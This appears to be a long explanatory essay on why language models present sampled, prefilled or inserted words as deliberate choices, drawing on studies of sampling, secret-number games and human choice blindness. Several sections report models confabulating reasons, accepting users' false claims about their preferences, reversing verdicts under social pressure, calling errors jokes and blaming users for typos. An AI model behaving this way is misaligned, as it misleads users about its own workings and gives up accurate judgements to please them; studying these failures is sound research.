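# Why language models describe sampled or accidental outputs as deliberate choices

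## Sampling, inserted text and the question "why did you say that?"

Large language models write by drawing words at random, using probabilities they compute. When a user asks about one of those words, the model often describes it as a deliberate choice. Suppose a user asks for a random number from 1 to 10 and the model answers 3. When the user asks why, the model says that everybody picks 7, so it chose something less predictable.

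That exchange is invented, but real models produce similar text. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, asked six models for random numbers 75,600 times in all. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, writes out its deliberation before it answers. In about 60 percent of calls, that text moved from elaborate methods to picking a number by something like instinct. Occasionally it gave a mood as the reason, with a high number for feeling energetic and a lower one for feeling calm.

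Intentional framing means describing an output as something the speaker meant or chose for a reason. Whether that framing is accurate for the 3 depends on how the 3 got into the text.

### How a reply comes about

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how a model produces a reply. The network takes in the user's request, any hidden instructions and whatever part of the reply already exists. It computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. A separate routine, the decoder, then picks a token and adds it to the text, and the network starts again on the longer text. In sampling, the decoder picks at random according to the probabilities, so a token with a probability of 0.2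 is picked about one time in five.

The formula contains a setting, the temperature, that controls how much room the draw has. If token i has the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature moves probability towards the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software usually treats that setting as a special case and takes the highest-scoring token without any draw, which engineers call greedy decoding. Some providers no longer let users touch the dial. OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores, though losing the control is not the same as losing the draw.

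Suppose each answer in the opening exchange is a single token, with these probabilities, also invented, at temperature 1: 0.40 for 7, 0.20 for 3, 0.15 for 8, and the remaining 0.25 split equally among the other seven numbers. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. The squares for 7, 3 and 8 are 0.16, 0.04 and 0.0225, and the total over all ten numbers is about 0.231, so the probability of 7 rises to 0.16 / 0.231, or 0.69.

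| Answer | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 |
| The other seven together | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0 |

The run uses temperature 1 and produces 3. Hydari and Iqbal describe the draw as a lookup on a line from 0 to 1, where the ten numbers are laid out in order and each takes up a length equal to its probability. The 3 covers about 0.07 to 0.27, and the 7 covers about 0.38 to 0.78. A random number generator returns a value, say 0.15, and the decoder picks the 3. If the generator had returned 0.50, the decoder would have picked the 7, even though every score in the network would have been the same.

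### Two questions inside one "why"

"Why did you say 3?" combines two questions. The first is why 3 had a fifth of the probability. Something in the model's training, together with the wording of the request, gave 3 a higher score than 4 or 9. The second is why 3 came out instead of 7 on this run. Nothing in the model explains that, because the same scores can lead to either number. The difference came only from the random value 0.15, which was generated independently of the conversation, the user and which numbers people like.

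*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) expresses this division as T = f(D, U), where T is the token, D is the probability distribution the network computes from the text so far, and U is noise from outside the network. D and U together determine the token, so a "random" token can still be fully caused. Most software uses a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that returns the same sequence whenever it starts from the same state. An engineer who had recorded that state could therefore replay the run and get 3 every time. The replay would completely explain what caused the 3, but it would not give a reason for it.

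In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) directly computed how likely models were to pick each number, by adding up the probabilities of the token sequences that spell it. The study covered 18 families of openly available models, none larger than 8 billion parameters. For the range 1 to 10, 7 was the most likely answer in 28 of 33 combinations of assistant model and prompt format. Assistant models also almost never returned the first or last number of a range. People favour 7 as well. In surveys that Ansari cites, 28.4 percent of 1,770 respondents picked it from the digits 0 to 9. The models may have learned the habit from people, but Ansari could not test this because their developers have not published the data from the later stages of training.

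An accurate reply would answer the two questions separately, for example: "A few numbers, including 7 and 3, come up more often than others when I answer this, probably because of patterns in my training. It was chance that 3 came up this time." This reply doesn't require access to the exact probabilities. The reply in the opening exchange, that 7 was too predictable, gives a reason for a random outcome and implies that 7 was less likely than 3, when it was twice as likely.

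Models sometimes mention randomness, but not consistently. Coronado-Blázquez found that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, added notes to some of its answers even though the request forbade extra text. According to one note, the number was a placeholder because an AI model cannot really generate random numbers. According to another, the number was random and would differ with every request. The second note is more accurate about how the number was drawn, but wrong that it would always differ. With the invented probabilities above, two separate runs would give the same number about 23 percent of the time.

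Chance affects some answers much more than others. In Ansari's measurements, the assistant version of Google's Gemma 3 4B gave 17 a probability of 0.9996 when asked for a number from 1 to 30, with "Answer: " already in place at the start of its reply. Random sampling has almost no effect on that answer, so "why 17?" is almost entirely a question about the model. Entropy is the usual measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. When entropy is low, explaining the probabilities comes close to explaining the output.

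Greedy decoding removes the random draw but not every accident. Ansari ran the same models with greedy decoding on two kinds of hardware, and the most likely answer differed in 8 of 125 comparisons. When two candidates are almost tied, a rounding difference in the arithmetic can change which one ranks first.

### Kinds of accidental output

Here, an output is accidental if the random draw, or someone other than the model, determined that it appeared instead of an alternative. The 3 is the mildest case, a draw among plausible options. A favourite colour is also such a draw, and Chatzi and colleagues use one to illustrate what happens to the explanation. The model answers that its favourite colour is blue and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. They then replace "blue" with "purple" and rerun the rest with the same noise as before, and the model says that purple is the colour of lavender.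 The stated reason changes with the word because the network computes the second sentence from a text that already contains the first.

The consequences are more serious when a model can act as well as talk. Hydari and Iqbal give an artificial example of a customer-support system that has a 0.637 probability of looking up an order, 0.202 of escalating the case, 0.142 of asking for clarification and 0.019 of denying the request. A manager who asks why the system escalated a particular complaint is in the same position as the user who asked about the 3.

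Sampling sometimes picks a token to which the model gave a low probability. As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, temperature never reduces any token's probability to zero. If poor tokens together hold one thousandth of the probability at each step, a 500-token reply will contain at least one of them about 39 percent of the time. Developers therefore often exclude the least likely tokens before sampling, keeping either a fixed number of the most likely tokens (top-k) or the smallest set whose combined probability reaches a given threshold (top-p).

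An improbable draw can reverse an answer. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, showed two open-weight models a log with seven warnings and asked whether it recorded more than five. Across questions of this sort, the decoder's cut-off left the false answer reachable in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma 4 26B but only 31 of 480 for Qwen 3.6 27B. When the false answer was reachable, it came out about one time in five, sometimes even though the model had rated the true answer higher. A reader who sees only the text cannot tell such a slip from a false answer that the model rated highest. If asked "why did you say no?" after such a slip, the model would have to explain a word that it had rated below the alternative.

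A prefill is text that someone else places at the start of the assistant's turn. The model continues from where it stops, so the words it explains may not have been sampled at all. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommends the technique to developers for setting the format of a reply or keeping a character consistent. In an example from another version of the page, the developer writes that the assistant has no favourite colour, but that if it had to pick, "it would be green because". The model then supplies a reason for a colour the developer picked. This works at any temperature, including zero, even if the model would have given the inserted words almost no probability. According to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from a maker of agent software, Claude 4.6 and later models no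 longer accept prefills. Researchers can still use them on models they run themselves, as Ansari did.

In all these cases the model is explaining a word already in the text, but a model can also report a secret choice that it never made. Suppose a user tells it to pick a number secretly and answer only "DONE". Its internal state at that point depends on the text so far, which is the same in every run, so the state can't represent 7 in one run and 4 in another. If the user later asks for the number and the model answers 7, the number was not settled until that answer. Shkolnikov confirmed this by experiment and uses the term "deferred commitment" for the error of treating the later report as evidence of an earlier choice. The model may well have leaned towards 7 all along, but a leaning that is identical in every run is a tendency rather than the choice the user asked about.

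When the user asks "why?", then, the network works from the conversation so far, in which a drawn 3, a prefilled 3 and a 3 with a probability of 0.999 appear as the same text. Through a mechanism called attention, it can also use internal values from earlier positions, including much of the computation behind the original scores, and a model could in principle draw on these to explain itself. But the random number never enters the network, so the model cannot recover it. An explanation that sounds sincere but does not come from the actual cause is called a confabulation, a term psychologists also apply to people.

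### Base models, assistants and four views

Developers first train a network to predict the next token on a very large body of text, which produces a base model. A base model continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, a model that writes the turns of a particular character, the assistant persona. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to reproduce the assistant's side of example conversations. In preference training, people or other models compare alternative replies, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model generates replies, a grader scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Companies combine these methods differently, and the last two overlap.

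Post-training changes how much of a model's output is left to chance, which complicates comparing a base model with its assistant version to find out which stage produces intentional framing. In all 15 pairs that Ansari could compare, the assistant version spread its probability over the numbers from 1 to 30 less evenly than the base version did. The base version of Gemma 3 4B gave 17 a probability slightly below 1 in 30, while the assistant version was almost certain to pick it. If a base model and an assistant both say "17" and then defend it, the base model may be defending a chance result and the assistant an answer it was very likely to give.

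There are four possible explanations for why models describe sampled outputs as deliberate choices, and more than one could be true. The first is that people with reasons for their words wrote nearly all the training text, so a question about a word prompts the sort of answer a person would give. The second is mainly about post-training, which rewards an assistant persona that sounds coherent and stands by what it says. The third is that models have never learned what their own sampling is, since nothing in training marks a token as sampled. The fourth is that some claims of intention are accurate, because the network had already determined the word, or its purpose, before sampling.

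## What models say about choices they did not make

The secret-number game is the clearest case of a choice that a model did not make, because no run can contain a choice of its own when the question is asked. Shkolnikov, an independent researcher, played it with two openly available models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and published the results in a September 2026 preprint.

### A secret that never existed

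Shkolnikov gave each model ten options, numbered 0 to 9, each standing for a two-digit number, and told it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The test software, rather than the model, wrote the "DONE" into the conversation, then added five yes/no questions with prewritten answers. The software could stop before the first question or after any of the five and ask which option the model had chosen. Shkolnikov then measured the probability the model gave to each of the ten digits, rather than having it write a reply.

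Shkolnikov found that the answers were spread across the ten options, although every game reached "DONE" through the same text and the model's state was therefore the same each time. If the model had settled on the same option in every game, much as the assistant version of Gemma 3 4B almost always answers 17, nearly all the probability would have gone to one digit.

By contrast, the models reliably reported a choice when the conversation contained one. In one condition, the hidden instructions included the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." The models then assigned about 99.9 percent of the answer probability to 8. When asked for the number itself rather than its position in the list, both models answered correctly in all 160 cases.

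In another condition, the software sampled an option and placed it in the conversation. The model's later preference matched that option in about 99 percent of branches. A model will defend a sampled "3" in the same way.

Shkolnikov collected explanations by asking the models, "Why did you choose that option?" They had to answer in one sentence beginning "I chose index N because", with a number in place of N, and a simple rule extracted the number. The explanations matched whichever option appeared in the text. In a control condition, the instructions supplied both a choice and a reason, that 8 is an even-numbered option, and the models repeated that reason.

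The test is limited as evidence of a habit, however. The required opening already contained "I chose" and "because", so a model that followed the instruction had to describe the output as intentional. The experiment therefore shows what models give these explanations for, but not how often they would give one unprompted.

### The guessing game and "belief drift"

Shkolnikov designed the experiment partly as a reply to *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026). In that paper, Luo, Xu and colleagues had one model choose a secret target from a list of ten numbers or ten named things, while a second model tried to find it with yes/no questions. After each turn, they copied the conversation and used the copy to ask the first model for its target's position in the list. The main game continued without that question, so one answer could not influence the next.

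Their main measure is the drift rate, the number of times the named target changed divided by the number of turns. These are the rates, in percent, for the four models without extra reasoning:

| Model holding the secret | Guessing a number | Guessing a named thing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43 | 23 |
| Seed-1.6 | 17 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38 | 38 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 12 |

For all four models, at least 95 percent of dialogues contained a change. Luo and colleagues set the temperature of these models to zero, so sampling did not cause the changes. They concluded that a model's internal goal shifts during the game, even when its answers remain consistent.

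Shkolnikov proposes instead that there was never a goal to shift. Each new question and answer changes the text, which changes the model's state, and the new state may favour a different target. Repeated questioning of Gemma and Qwen produced similar drift when the conversation contained no choice, but the drift rate fell to essentially zero when the instructions stated one. Luo and colleagues also report that targets shift unless the selection appears in the model's context, so the disagreement is mainly about whether to call this behaviour a changing belief.

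One of Shkolnikov's corrections supports the alternative reading. Luo and colleagues worded their question as an override, telling the model to set its other instructions aside and give only the position. Shkolnikov's first analysis of that wording matched the wrong records, and the corrected version withdrew part of the original finding. It still found that the override wording changed the answers mainly when no choice existed, which would be expected if the question itself helps to produce the answer.

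Luo and colleagues also tried to eliminate the drift by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 14B to keep its later answers close to its first one. The drift rate in the number game fell from 37 to 14 percent, but a judge model still found contradictions in the yes/no answers of every dialogue. The training had made the model report its target more consistently without producing a target that determined its other answers.

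Both studies required models to answer with a position in the list. A model that followed this instruction could not reply that it had made no choice, so neither study measures how often models would say so in ordinary conversation.

### Crediting a model with the opposite preference

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) let models answer in their own words. The design adapts psychologists' work on choice blindness, in which people often fail to notice that an experimenter has swapped their choice and then justify the swapped one. Fifteen models from eight companies each compared 200 pairs of chatbot responses, chose the better response in each pair and gave reasons. The next message congratulated the model on preferring the response it had rejected and asked what made that response stronger. The model's original choice and reasons were still available in the conversation.

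Wu ran the models at temperature zero, so these first choices were not randomly sampled. The test measures whether a model will give reasons for a preference merely because the user attributes it to the model. Nine of the fifteen models did so in at most 1.5 percent of trials. The other six accepted the false attribution in 4.1 to 33.0 percent of trials. In a control condition, the user's message had the same wording but named the response the model had actually chosen, which separates the effect of the false attribution from the effect of asking a second time.

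Wu prints one exchange in which DeepSeek-V3 accepted a user's false account of its choice. The model had chosen Response B, saying that B tried to move the conversation towards practical steps and that Response A was vague and repetitive. When the user thanked it for preferring A, it praised A for giving the specific information the user wanted and called B a confusing tangent. These reasons contradicted the earlier ones, which were still visible a few lines above. The exchange comes from a pilot in which the model corrected the user 99 times out of 100, so it is only weak evidence of how common such acceptance is.

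The form of the first answer mattered much more. When the models gave only a letter, without reasons, acceptance of the user's false claim rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it went from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Six models still corrected the user almost every time, and in one model acceptance fell. Wu concludes that some models had been detecting the error by comparing the user's claim with their own written reasons, while others looked again at the two responses. The six models that kept correcting the user may simply have checked the letter they had given, which is enough to show that the user is wrong.

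Social pressure had a far larger effect. In the condition Wu calls sycophancy, the user correctly stated which response the model had preferred, then said the other was much better and suggested reconsidering. The median acceptance rate across thirteen models was 91.4 percent. Wu excluded the remaining two because a coding error had combined the pressure with a false attribution. These models were changing their verdict to please the user, which is different from claiming to have held the new verdict all along. But a model that reliably corrects false claims about its preference may still abandon that preference as soon as someone disagrees.

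Models also accepted the false attribution more often when their initial preference was weak. Wu counted a preference as weak if it disagreed with the human annotator's choice, which is only an indirect sign of how close the decision was for the model. A second model checked the classifications of all the replies and agreed with the first classifier on 95.8 percent of the trials with a false attribution, so the acceptance rates probably do not depend much on which model did the classifying.

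Together with the secret-number game, these results suggest that the habit is less uniform than a single invented exchange would imply. When the conversation contains a clear record that contradicts the user, most models correct the user and don't give reasons for a choice they didn't make, but a sampled "3" leaves no such record.

### The seahorse emoji

In 2025, many people saw a related behaviour when they asked chatbots for the seahorse emoji, which does not exist. *llms and the seahorse emoji*, a short blog post, quotes an analysis by Theia Vogel, who noted that a proposal for such an emoji failed in 2018 and that many people are also convinced it exists. A model asked for it typically introduces a seahorse emoji and then outputs a fish, a horse or a dragon.

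In transcripts that users have posted online, models asked for a seahorse emoji usually produce the wrong animal, notice the mistake, try to correct it and produce another wrong one. Several then describe the mistakes as jokes. In one reply attributed to GPT-5, the model writes "Just kidding!" after a failed attempt, fails again and promises to stop messing around. Another chatbot tells the user that it was "just messing" with them, offers the real seahorse and produces a horse. In a transcript attributed to Claude 4, the model correctly concludes after two wrong animals that the emoji probably doesn't exist, then reverses itself when the user asks whether it is sure.

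The joke is a poor explanation, since the model keeps making the same kind of mistake after saying the joke is over. Brian Huang gives a better explanation of the wrong symbol in another blog post, *Is there a seahorse emoji?* To write any word, the network builds an internal pattern close to the one that stands for that word in its vocabulary. For a seahorse emoji, it builds something like "seahorse" plus "emoji", but the vocabulary has no matching entry, so the final step selects something nearby, such as a tropical fish or a horse. Once that symbol is in the text, the network processes it as part of the conversation and can detect the mismatch with the promised seahorse.

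On Huang's account, the first half of a typical correction, "That's a dragon, I meant a seahorse," may be roughly accurate, because the network's internal pattern did represent a seahorse. Nothing in the account matches the second half, "Just kidding." Futurism's *In Its Confusion* presents the episode as ChatGPT making things up to satisfy the user, which could explain why the model keeps trying but not why it would call its errors a joke.

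This evidence is anecdotal. Users post the funniest transcripts, often without saying which settings or version they used, and the posts do not show how often a model says it was joking instead of apologising. The case also differs from a random draw, because the missing vocabulary entry makes some wrong symbol likely on every run.

### Words that fit badly

A controlled experiment in which the true cause was certain produced the same kind of excuse. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) had 19 open models answer simple factual questions while software replaced every "the" they wrote with an unrelated word, such as "scarf". The model then continued from the altered text. Each model went through 10,100 trials, and nobody asked it about the odd words, so any comment on them was unprompted.

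After "scarf" appeared throughout its answer, Gemma 3 27B pointed out the odd word and explained that it had been trying to be playful. After "Rowboat" appeared in an answer about the days of the week, Qwen 2.5 72B said it had meant to write "That's all!" and added "My mistake!" This apology treats the word as a mistake but still implies that the model intended to write something else. Qwen 2.5 14B blamed the user for a typo that the user had not made.

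Fewer than one reply in a thousand stated that a word had been replaced, and some of those placed the replacement in the user's question. Cetoli says invented explanations were typical of the replies that engaged with the problem but does not count these explanations, so the experiment cannot show how often models explained the word as a joke rather than as a slip or a typo.

Most replies offered no explanation. A panel of three judge models rated 62 to 97 percent of replies, depending on the model, as incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the intruding word. The share that explicitly commented on the word ranged from 1 percent for Phi-4 and one of the Gemma 4 models to 46 percent for Qwen 2.5 14B and a small DeepSeek model. Size did not predict which models would comment. After the replacements, all 19 models' next words were less predictable, by Cetoli's measure, than in an undisturbed answer,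 so the replacements affected the probabilities even where the reply did not mention them. The largest models in the test had about 72 billion parameters, and Cetoli ran several in compressed form, so these rates may not hold for the strongest commercial systems.

Models often disown text that someone else inserted into their responses. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) found that ten open models claimed on average to have intended about a quarter of the responses that someone else had begun for them, and disowned the rest. Cetoli also cites an experiment by Jack Lindsey in which models could partly distinguish their own outputs from inserted ones.

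A model can disown a word without knowing where it came from. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) concerns models that researchers push off topic by altering their internal activity. Such a model sometimes stops in the middle of a reply, says that it has made a mistake and starts again. Internal features linked to self-correction were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic text as in comparable replies without a correction, and they began to change before the correction appeared. But the model also restarted when researchers simply placed off-topic text in the reply, so the restarts do not show that it detects the interference itself.

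How well a word fits its context can therefore explain both why a model rejects some outputs and why it gives reasons for others. "Scarf" in the middle of a sentence about Canberra is clearly out of place, so a model has grounds to reject it, whether the model sampled the word or someone inserted it. When a model is asked for a number from 1 to 10, 3 and 7 both fit. There is no mismatch to detect, whether the number was sampled or inserted, so it is easiest for the model to continue with a reason in these cases.

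## The explanation from training text

People usually give a reason when asked why they picked a restaurant or a word. People wrote most of the text that base models learn to predict, so the models also learn that reasons tend to follow such questions. In interviews, novels and forum threads, "Why did you pick that one?" more often leads to an answer beginning "Because" than to an answer about chance. A model that gives a reason for a sampled number such as 3 may be continuing the conversation in the usual way. This explanation doesn't depend on any later training as an assistant.

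Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, writes that when a user asks for an explanation, the system runs the same next-token procedure again, without inspecting its training data or weights. Sarkar calls the results "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to explain, and regards them as outputs like any other. In one example Sarkar cites, a New York lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a court case it had invented was real. ChatGPT said it was and named legal databases that supposedly held it.

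Sarkar concludes that models cannot explain themselves. This is true of the random draw, but it is too strong as a claim about why 3 had a fifth of the probability, because attention gives the second run some access to the first.

Sarkar also points out that people rarely mention neurons when they explain themselves, and their explanations still work. A model's explanation can likewise leave out the arithmetic. Shkolnikov cites the philosopher Donald Davidson's distinction between a reason that merely makes sense of an action and the reason for which someone acted, which must be one of the action's causes. The problem with "everybody picks 7" is that it makes sense of the 3 but did not cause it to be drawn instead of another number.

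### Inferring an author

A learned link between "why" and "because" would explain why a model gives a reason, but not why the reason suits the particular word. A deeper version of the argument is that knowing what a writer believes and wants helps to predict the next sentence. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that models learn to infer such things from text, sometimes forming a partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced it. That representation then influences the text the model generates, much as a writer's intention influences their writing.

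Andreas tested this in a small experiment with an invented encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of statements, some believed a different set, and the rest believed both sets, including the contradictions between them. Each of the 10,000 articles listed ten statements that its single author believed. Andreas trained a small network on the articles without author labels.

The encyclopedia as a whole contradicted itself, but most of the network's articles did not. About 31 percent fitted the first kind of author, 33 percent fitted the second, and 36 percent mixed the two sets. A simple classifier could identify the kind of author with 98 percent accuracy from the network's internal state early in an article. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first kind of author, the network produced that author's statements 89 percent of the time.

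Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. They found one unit whose activity predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92 percent accuracy, although the network had never seen the star ratings. Fixing that unit at a high or low value changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

Both experiments tested simple traits in networks older and much smaller than today's assistants. They show that training on prediction alone can lead a model to infer traits of the author, and that these inferences affect later text. They do not show that a model infers anything as specific as a fondness for the number 3. Andreas accepts that real models infer writers' states less cleanly than the model trained on the encyclopedia.

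When a model writes its own text, the random draws help determine which author it infers. In an example from Andreas, a model has produced "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and then samples "sentient". To continue plausibly, it has to predict what else a believer in sentient rutabagas would think. A single draw introduced this believer, and the text then develops much as it would if a real believer had been writing all along.

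In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) apply a similar idea to conversation. They distinguish the simulator, which is the network together with its sampling routine and user interface, from the simulacra, which are the characters that appear in its text. A character can have preferences and reasons, as a character in a play does, but the simulator has none. They compare the system to an improvising performer rather than an actor with a script, because it does not settle on one character in advance. Many characters fit the text so far, and each new sentence rules some of them out.

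Their main illustration is the game of twenty questions. A user asks the model to think of an object and tries to identify it with yes/no questions. A human player would normally pick an object and stick to it. The model instead gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and each answer narrows the set of objects that still fit. If the user gives up, the model names one of them. If the user then regenerates that reply, the model sometimes names a different object that fits all the same answers, which could not happen if it had settled on an object at the start.

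Shkolnikov later measured the same effect with a secret-number game. Shanahan and colleagues note that developers can easily remove the effect by letting the model write the object down in a hidden monologue before the questions begin.

### A worked inference

Suppose a model has to continue a conversation in which someone is about to name a number from 1 to 10, and there are only two kinds of speaker. One is attached to the number 3 and says it with probability 0.9. The other is indifferent and says each number with probability 0.1. Based on the text before the number, the speaker is 30 percent likely to be the attached kind and 70 percent likely to be the indifferent kind. These figures are invented and separate from the ones used earlier for the opening exchange.

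Bayes' rule gives the probability of each speaker after the 3. It multiplies each speaker's starting probability by the probability that this speaker says 3, then divides by the sum of these products, 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34.

| Speaker | Before the 3 | Chance of saying 3 | Product | After the 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attached to 3 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Indifferent | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

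The update makes a personal reason more likely to come next. Suppose an attached speaker asked "why 3?" gives a personal reason 90 percent of the time, and an indifferent speaker 20 percent of the time. With the starting probabilities, the probability of a personal reason is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. After the update, it is 0.76.

This is good reasoning for a story or a transcript. A real speaker said the number, or a novelist gave it to a character, so the 3 contains information about that speaker or character. A reader would draw the same conclusion, and training favours it because it helps a model predict the rest of the text.

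The reasoning fails when the model's own decoder has drawn the 3. The network gave 3 a probability of 0.34, the total in the calculation above, and a random value picked it. There was no speaker whose attachment to 3 could have produced the number. If the draw had picked 7 instead, the same rule would have reduced the probability of a speaker attached to 3 from 0.30 to about 0.05, assuming that speaker spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other nine numbers. The later text would then have described someone with quite different tastes, although the network had been in the same state just before the draw.

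The mistake is hard to see in the text itself. Over many runs, the results look the same as if someone had first drawn a speaker at random, one who preferred 3 in 30 percent of cases, and let that speaker name a number and explain it. The only difference is that the model produces the number before it produces a speaker who wanted it.

### Observing an action and performing one

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) described this error before chatbots became widespread. The paper calls it self-delusion and illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told which box holds the prize always opens that box. A model learns from recordings of the expert but never sees what the expert was told.

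The model works well as a predictor. Before the expert acts, it gives each box a probability of one half, and once the expert opens box 1, it correctly gives probability one to the prize being there. When the model has to act by itself, it draws a box at random, since each is equally likely, and treats its own draw as if the expert had made it. It then gives probability one to the prize being in whichever box it drew, when the correct probability is still one half.

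The error comes from confusing two operations. Observing an action gives evidence about its causes, because the expert's knowledge led to the choice. Setting an action from outside, which statisticians call an intervention, gives no such evidence. With θ for the hidden fact and a for the action, the two cases are

observing: P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) P(θ) / P(a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

In the example with the number 3, θ is the kind of speaker. Observing the 3 raises the probability of the attached speaker to 0.79, and the probability of a personal reason rises to 0.76. Treating the 3 as an intervention leaves these probabilities at 0.30 and 0.41. Ortega and colleagues apply this distinction to language models and include the writer's intention and emotional state among the hidden facts. In their analysis, the user's words should count as observations and the model's own words as interventions,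 but a standard language model processes both as the same kind of symbol.

One of their simulations shows how strong the effect can be. A model imitates an expert who plays a slot machine with five levers. One lever pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert pulls the best lever with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. In one published run where the model treated its own pulls as observations, it pulled lever 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although lever 1 was the best, and won only five times. In all three runs where it treated its pulls as interventions, it was mostly pulling lever 1 by the end.

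Losing didn't correct the model because its own random choice counted for more than the evidence that the choice was bad. An expert who knows that lever 3 is best is six times as likely to pull it as an expert who knows that another lever is best, so each pull of lever 3 multiplies the odds in its favour by six. A loss is only a third as likely if lever 3 is best, so it divides those odds by three. A losing pull therefore still doubles the odds in favour of lever 3.

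Ortega and colleagues add that the error is small when the rest of the text identifies the hidden fact. If the conversation makes clear that the speaker is rolling a ten-sided die, the probability of the attached speaker might start at 0.01 instead of 0.30, and seeing a 3 would raise it only to 0.08. A bare request for a number gives almost no information about the speaker, so the draw has much more influence on that probability.

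Their remedy requires an expert during training. The model acts, and the expert then reveals what they would have done, so the model learns from the expert's choice without treating its own as evidence. Recordings alone are generally not enough, because they leave out what the expert knew, and base models learn entirely from such recordings. Treating a word as an intervention would only stop the model from drawing a false conclusion about the speaker. To reply that the number came from a random draw, the model would also need to know that its words come from sampling.

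### The reasons people give

Psychologists have good evidence that people explaining a choice often don't report its cause, although the argument so far has assumed that they do. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments on judgement and choice and concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes involved. When asked for a cause, people look for something that would plausibly produce such a response, and they are right when the real cause happens to be plausible.

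Their best-known example comes from a stall where shoppers judged clothes laid out in a row. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2020), shoppers strongly favoured the item on the far right, but none mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that position had mattered when asked. A blog post, *The limits of introspection*, reports that the rightmost item was four times as popular as the leftmost. Shoppers explained their choices by the qualities of the goods. Philosophers still argue about what the case proves. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings rely on a mistaken view of what introspection is supposed to detect.

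An experiment by Bem and McConnell, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, is even closer to the secret-number game. Students wrote essays against their own opinions under conditions that tend to shift those opinions. The experimenters then asked what the students had thought a week earlier. Students in the control group remembered correctly. Those whose opinions had shifted reported their new opinions as their old ones and noticed no change. They reconstructed a past attitude from a present one, much as a model reconstructs its secret number.

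Choice blindness shows the same thing in individual answers. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of the 354 swapped trials, or 13 percent. Even when the researchers counted every later sign of suspicion, participants detected no more than 26 percent of the swaps.

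Raters who didn't know which trials involved a swap found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between explanations of swapped choices and explanations of ordinary ones. Some participants justified their choice with a feature that only the swapped-in face had. Others mentioned something true only of the face they had originally picked, such as a smile when the woman in the swapped-in photograph was solemn, so an explanation could still reflect the first choice. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports the same effect for jam and tea, with shoppers detecting no more than a third of the swaps.

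If written explanations often give reasons that would plausibly lead to a choice, a network trained on them can learn to match choices with plausible reasons. It can do this from the words alone, without access to the causes of the choices. A perfect imitator of human explanations would therefore copy people's confabulations along with their accurate reports. These experiments do not show that people usually invent their reasons, since a card trick is a rare event. Johansson and colleagues raise that possibility only as a radical reading of their results.

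The research also gives reason to expect exceptions. Nisbett and Wilson observe that people readily explain why they like something, but when asked how they remembered their mother's maiden name, they typically say that it just came to them. Naming a random number may be more like remembering a name than liking something. If so, the training text should contain many replies such as "no reason, it just popped into my head", and it would better explain why a model gives reasons for a favourite colour than why it gives reasons for picking 3.

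### Slips, typos and retractions

People also write about accidents. They apologise for typos, correct themselves mid-sentence and add notes saying that they meant something else. Andreas concedes that training data include text written without any particular communicative intention and text from automated processes. A model trained on all this has examples of how to describe a word as unintended. So the general claim that people have reasons for their words can't by itself explain why a model calls one output a choice and another a mistake.

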